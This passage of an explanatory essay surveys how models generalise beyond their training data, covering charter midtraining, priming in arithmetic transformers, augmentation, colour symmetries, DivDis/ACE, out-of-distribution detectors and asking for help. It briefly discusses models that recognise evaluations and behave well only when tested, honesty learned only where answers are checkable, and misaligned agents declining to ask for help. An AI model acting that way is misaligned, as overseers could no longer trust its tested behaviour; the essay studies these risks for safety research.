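When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined how the model generalised, much as the initial blue weight determined the linear model's predictions for blue pictures. But 164 examples that separated the motives overrode 190 million tokens of documents. In CoinRun, too, 2% of the training levels made a large difference. A few informative examples can therefore have a large effect, which helps if developers can provide the right ones but also means that a few wrong ones could do harm.

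Asking the models about their motives did not reveal the change. The models in the table's first two rows endorsed the charter at about the same rate in conversation, although one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples used only five of them. Midtraining on the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. Neither rate is high enough to rely on. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed those two clauses in action with descriptions of them.

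These experiments used simple tasks and mostly a single training run for each condition. Baines and colleagues cite more encouraging work at Anthropic, in which training on documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles) improved behaviour on new agent tasks. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

### Broadening the training set

If a few informative examples can make such a difference, developers could include more of them. One proposal is to broaden alignment training by adding new kinds of decisions, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to take power. Developers would also vary the setting, length and details of each scenario so that the model learns to ignore these features.

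The proposal compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. It may fail on a fork with two tines, even if the material and viewing angle are familiar. Adding some two-tined forks to the training set would help, and the author hopes that adding a small share of unusual moral decisions would similarly help with alignment.

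The main objection, raised earlier, is that nobody knows how to characterise abstract dimensions such as ethics. A model may also make finer distinctions than its developers intend. For example, training for honesty could teach it to be honest in general, or only when somebody can check. Thousands of varied scenarios would not separate these two rules if the grader could check the answer in every one. The possible dimensions are also so numerous that any practical set of examples would cover them very thinly.

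Another objection is that if developers already have a process that reliably finds the right action in unfamiliar situations, they could use it directly. If the process gives only obvious answers, training on them may not help with the hard cases. The author replies that training makes the behaviour easier to produce and harder for a capable model to ignore than written instructions. This is a good reason to train on the answers, but it doesn't improve them.

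Unusual scenarios can also look artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, could reportedly identify evaluations with few false alarms, and Anthropic tried unsuccessfully to reduce this awareness in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model with this ability could treat "this is a test" as a feature of its input, and nearly every example of a dangerous decision that developers can safely use has that feature. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when this is a test" then fit the training data almost equally well. Testing the model on new scenarios doesn't show which rule it learned if it recognises those as tests too.

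## What can stand in for the missing variation

If a factor never varied in training, information about how to respond to it has to come from outside the training data. The engineer with the dead blue sensor could photograph a few objects with a working camera, add blue to the old pictures by computer, design a network that treats all colours alike, or collect unlabelled pictures after the repair. They could also have the model pass unfamiliar pictures to a person.

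### A few real examples

A few real examples can be surprisingly effective. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 5,000 multiplications of a number with up to five digits by a number with up to three. Accuracy was 0% when the first number had six digits. But when 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit first number, accuracy on new 35-digit examples rose to nearly 100%, and the network could still multiply short numbers. The researchers call this priming. About $9 \times 10^{34}$ numbers have 35 digits, so the 50 examples included only a tiny fraction of them.

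Training on a few long examples differs in kind from training on none. A rule could get every short product right and every long one wrong. If training contains no long products, this rule fits the data perfectly, so gradient descent has no error to correct, even after millions of steps. With 50 long products among 5,000 examples, the rule is wrong on 1% of them, and each pass through the data can reduce that error a little. The network needed about 1,500 passes to learn 35-digit multiplication, so it processed long examples about 75,000 times. Chen and colleagues therefore see no conflict between priming and their no-free-lunch theorem, which applies only when training contains no long examples.

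A few examples can still leave other unwanted rules in place, such as memorising the long examples. Priming failed with fewer than 25 examples, and the number needed grew slowly with training set size, from 30 for 1,000 training examples to 100 for 100,000. Mixing the long examples in from the start also mattered. A network trained on short numbers first and long ones afterwards needed about 1,000 long examples, and could then no longer multiply short numbers.

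Priming with 35-digit numbers didn't help with any length between 5 and 35, and priming with even lengths didn't help with odd ones. Jelassi and colleagues exceeded 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35 by using 500 examples spread over all those lengths. Whoever collects the examples therefore has to know which new conditions to sample and how to label them, which is easy for multiplication but not for real opportunities to seize power.

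### Simulated variation

When real examples are unavailable, an engineer can use augmentation, which means altering existing examples while keeping their labels. Colour jitter, for example, randomly changes the colours of each training image. Lengyel and colleagues found that colour jitter raised accuracy on car photographs with shifted hues from 55.6% to 80.7%, and improved accuracy on the original photographs by four percentage points.

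The augmentation has to vary the factor that differs in the unseen environment. The same researchers tried AugMix, a mixture of general-purpose image distortions, on photographs of flowers. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 75.5% on the original colours, but only from 13.4% to 16.0% on shifted hues.

The labels also have to remain correct after the change. If the engineer fills the dead blue channel with random values and keeps the old labels, blue varies without affecting the label, so a linear model learns a blue weight of zero, whatever the true weight is. Starting from zero without augmentation gave the same weight, but now the altered pictures appear to support it. Networks with different random starting weights would also converge on it, so comparing them would no longer reveal the problem.

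Some changes, such as snowfall, are too complicated to program by hand. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* therefore trains a second network $G(x, \delta)$ that takes an image $x$ and shows it under different conditions, where $\delta$ controls the amount or type of change. The classifier, with weights $w$, then trains on the most difficult versions of each image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} \; \ell(G(x,\delta), y; w)\right]$$

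$G$ can learn from unlabelled pictures, such as photographs with and without snow. On images with altered snow, frost, brightness or contrast, the method made classifiers trained on ImageNet up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the baselines. Combining two such networks could also prepare a classifier for two changes at once.

Each version of this method requires someone to know in advance which factor will change. If an engineer trains $G$ on snow, the classifier will be prepared for snow, but the procedure would not reveal that the blue sensor is about to start working.

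### Shared weights and symmetries

A designer can also restrict the rules a network can learn. The simplest restriction for colour is to use the same weight for all three channels, so a linear model computes $w(r + g + b)$. Suppose the training pictures contain only green, and the true weight for green is 2. Training sets $w = 2$, so the model also uses a weight of 2 for blue, despite never having trained on a blue picture. This is why copying the trained green weights to the other channels would have fixed the network trained only on green digits.

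If the true blue weight is $w_b$, the tied model's error on a blue picture is $|2 - w_b|$ times the blue value. An untied model that starts from zero has an error of $|w_b|$ times the blue value. The tied model therefore has the smaller error whenever $w_b$ is above 1, half the green weight. If $w_b = -1$, the tied model is off by 3 at $b = 1$, while the untied model is off by 1.

The engineer can't test the tie with green-only pictures. If red varies too, the engineer can at least compare red with green. Under the rule $2r - g + 3b$, with red and green equally distributed, the best tied weight is 0.5. This weight fits the training data badly, which would show that red and green have different effects. A good fit would give some reason to treat blue the same way, but it wouldn't prove that blue has the same effect.

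Tying also prevents a network from telling a green object from an equally bright blue one. The colour-equivariant networks of Lengyel and colleagues avoid this by applying each filter in three hues. A hue rotation of 120° moves each weight to the next channel, so a filter with weights $(w_r, w_g, w_b)$ has the copies $(w_b, w_r, w_g)$ and $(w_g, w_b, w_r)$. For a pure green pixel of brightness 1, the three responses are $w_g$, $w_r$ and $w_b$, so all three weights receive a training signal even when only the green channel is active. For a pure blue pixel, the responses are $w_b$, $w_g$ and $w_r$, the same numbers in shifted order. Later layers can recognise the shape from the numbers and the colour from their order.

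The table compares this design with colour jitter and with a colour-invariant input layer, which removes colour information before the rest of the network can use it.

| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted hues | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted hues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
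| Colour-invariant input layer | 68.7% | 59.0% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Each filter in three hues | 68.2% | 33.3% | 93.7% | 90.9% |

The three-hue network gained only 20 points on the shifted flowers because the hue shifts covered the whole colour wheel. Its accuracy peaked at the three shifts built into it, 0° and 120° in either direction.

The invariant layer lowered accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images by 18 points. It must remove useful information besides hue, because the network trained with colour jitter was nearly insensitive to hue and still scored 93.0%. When the task was to name both the digit and its colour, colour-invariant networks scored only 24% and 29%. A colour-blind network would score just 33% even if it recognised every digit, because it would have to guess among three colours.

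Similar restrictions help with long sums. With a separate embedding for each position, the best network of Jelassi and colleagues got 3.1% of six-digit additions right after training on up to five digits. With embeddings that depend on the distance between digits, the best one got 98.3% of 15-digit additions right. But with the same change, accuracy was 0% when multiplying six-digit numbers by three-digit numbers, so the researchers turned to priming.

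*Position Coupling* (2024) goes further by giving digits with the same place value the same position label. Small transformers trained on additions of up to 160 digits could then add numbers of up to 500 digits. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reached about two to three times the trained length for multiplication and for sums of many numbers. *Position Coupling* depends on its designers knowing that addition works the same way in every column. For tasks such as behaving ethically, nobody has found a comparably exact structure to build in.

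### Unlabelled data from the new environment

Unlabelled pictures from the repaired camera would show the engineer that blue can vary, though not how it affects the label. Some methods use such data to find several rules that agree in training and differ in the new environment. One of them, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs, or heads. With two heads $f_1$ and $f_2$, the basic idea is to minimise

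$$L(f_1) + L(f_2) + \lambda\, I\big(f_1(X'); f_2(X')\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss on labelled training data and $X'$ is an unlabelled input from the new environment. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. A person can then look at inputs on which the heads disagree and choose between them.

The intended rule has to be among those the method finds. Suppose half the blue objects are cups and half are bowls. On these objects, the shape rule, which ignores blue, always disagrees with the rule that swaps its answers when an object is blue, so either prediction determines the other. Their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed, and the penalty would discourage this pair. It would favour pairing the shape rule with one that calls every blue object a cup, because a constant prediction carries no information about the other rule's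 predictions. If blue really did reverse the labels, neither head would have learned the intended rule.

*CoinRun* applies a similar idea to the agents that ran past the coin. Its method, ACE, collected images from 50 unlabelled levels with moved coins and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two rewards. For another agent, a person chose the correct reward after seeing one image for each candidate. That agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

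| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random movements to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, with both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the success rate alone. Still, it missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how well it works elsewhere, and the company that developed it, Aligned AI, employs two of the paper's authors.

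The unlabelled levels showed that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but it took the person's choice to show which one mattered. The prudent agent didn't need that choice because it could pursue both goals in the same level. If getting the coin had made it impossible to reach the end, averaging the rewards wouldn't have shown which goal to give up. All these methods also need data from the new environment before mistakes there become serious.

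### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A model might at least detect that an input is outside its training data. For a linear model, the engineer can check whether each new input has a nonzero part at right angles to the training span. For $(1, 1, 1)$, this part is $(0, 0, 1)$, so the input lies outside the span.

GradOrth, the method of Behpour and colleagues, applies a related test to a trained network. As in the linear model, each gradient is an error multiplied by an input, so a layer's training gradients lie in the span of its training inputs. GradOrth takes a small sample of training images and finds the main directions in their last-layer inputs, keeping enough to account for 97% of the total squared length. It then projects each new image's gradient onto these directions and takes a short projection as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The threshold is typically set so that 95% of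 familiar images pass. The share of unfamiliar images that also passed was 2.71 to 8.05 percentage points lower with GradOrth than with strong earlier methods.

The dead sensor shows how such a test can fail. If the engineer applied it to raw colour values, $(1, 1, 1)$ and the familiar picture $(1, 1, 0)$ would have projections of the same length, so the test could distinguish them only if their errors differed. Measuring the part outside the span would avoid this problem, but only if the blue signal reaches the layer being measured. If the network's first layer has blue weights of zero, a pure blue cup produces the same activity as a black one, and no detector that relies on later layers can distinguish them.

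Detectors can also miss things that people find obvious. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images with artefacts that were absent from training. When the classifier's task involved reddish skin lesions, most methods detected red ink marks better than black, green or purple ones. They did better when the ink resembled the region that the classifier uses for its decision.

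The study measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. On the skin images, average AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, by 7.1 points among methods that use the network's internal features and by 1.5 points among methods based on its confidence. Digitally recolouring the artefacts had similar effects, so other differences between the images probably don't explain the result. In chest X-rays, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones when the classifier had trained on bright hearts. The pattern reversed when the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images.

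A likely explanation is that many detectors discount directions in which the training features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures a shift in units of the training data's standard deviation, so a shift of 10 counts as only 1 if the standard deviation is 10. Differences in ink colour fell mainly along high-variance directions. By contrast, raw readings from a dead blue sensor have a standard deviation of zero, so any blue at all would stand out.

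Colour jitter didn't reliably fix the problem, and a strong version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several methods. But Anthony and colleagues needed images of artefacts in different colours to find those directions, so this remedy also depends on examples of the kind of change the detector will face.

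### Abstaining and asking for help

Detecting an unfamiliar situation is useful only if the system then does something safer than guessing. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut argues that it should recognise its uncertainty, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

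Plaut and his colleagues tested asking for help in CoinRun by letting the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level. Two established types of detector did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that they were designed to detect more obvious changes than a small coin in a new place. In the two best methods, both simple, the agent asked for help either when its probability for its preferred action fell below a threshold or at random moments throughout the level. Asking at random moments works because an agent stuck at the wall will eventually ask, but it would be little use if reaching the wall had already caused serious harm.

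Language-model agents can also stop when a task looks risky. The same group tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks. In one condition, the instructions told the model to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment didn't test instructions that encouraged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the whole improvement.

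Asking for help also has theoretical guarantees. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it learned carries over to similar situations. For the repaired camera, this measure would have to count a blue cup as different from a red one, because an agent that compared only shapes wouldn't ask for help.

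Asking for help also requires someone who knows the answer and can respond in time. An agent with bad goals might choose not to ask. Plaut acknowledges this and proposes the approach as part of training for alignment, not as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

### Dividing the existing data

Researchers can also look for new environments in data they already have. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, do this with a method called cross-risk minimisation:

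1. It divides the training data at random into two halves and trains a network on each.
2. Each network predicts the labels of the examples it isn't training on. If it is confidently wrong, the method often replaces the label with the prediction. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. This makes both networks rely increasingly on easy but misleading features.
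3. Examples that either network ends up misclassifying, judged by the original labels, form one environment, and the rest form the other.

The researchers then apply a method such as robust optimisation to the new environments. Ideally, cross-risk minimisation puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in a second. The colour-only rule is then wrong on every image in the second environment, while the shape-only rule is wrong on 25% of the images in each, so robust optimisation selects the shape-only rule. On Colored MNIST, robust optimisation gave 69.5% accuracy in the worst group of images with the new environments, compared with 10.2% with the original ones, where the resulting model relies on colour.

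This works if the misleading feature is easier to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the same pooled data could come from a task in which colour is reliable and shape is misleading. Cross-risk minimisation would then steer the model away from the reliable feature, and nothing in the pooled data would show the mistake.

Dividing the data can expose a correlation only if some examples break it. In Waterbirds, another of the test datasets, most birds appear against their usual background, but about 5% of the training pictures show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. The method can separate these pictures and give them more influence. It couldn't do so if there were none. Any division writes the pooled distribution as a mixture of the new environments,

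$$P = \sum_k \pi_k P_k \quad \text{with every } \pi_k > 0$$

If an event $A$ has probability zero in the pooled data, then $\sum_k \pi_k P_k(A) = 0$. None of these terms can be negative, so $A$ has probability zero in every new environment. For example, the blue value is zero in every pile of the broken camera's pictures, no matter how the engineer sorts them.
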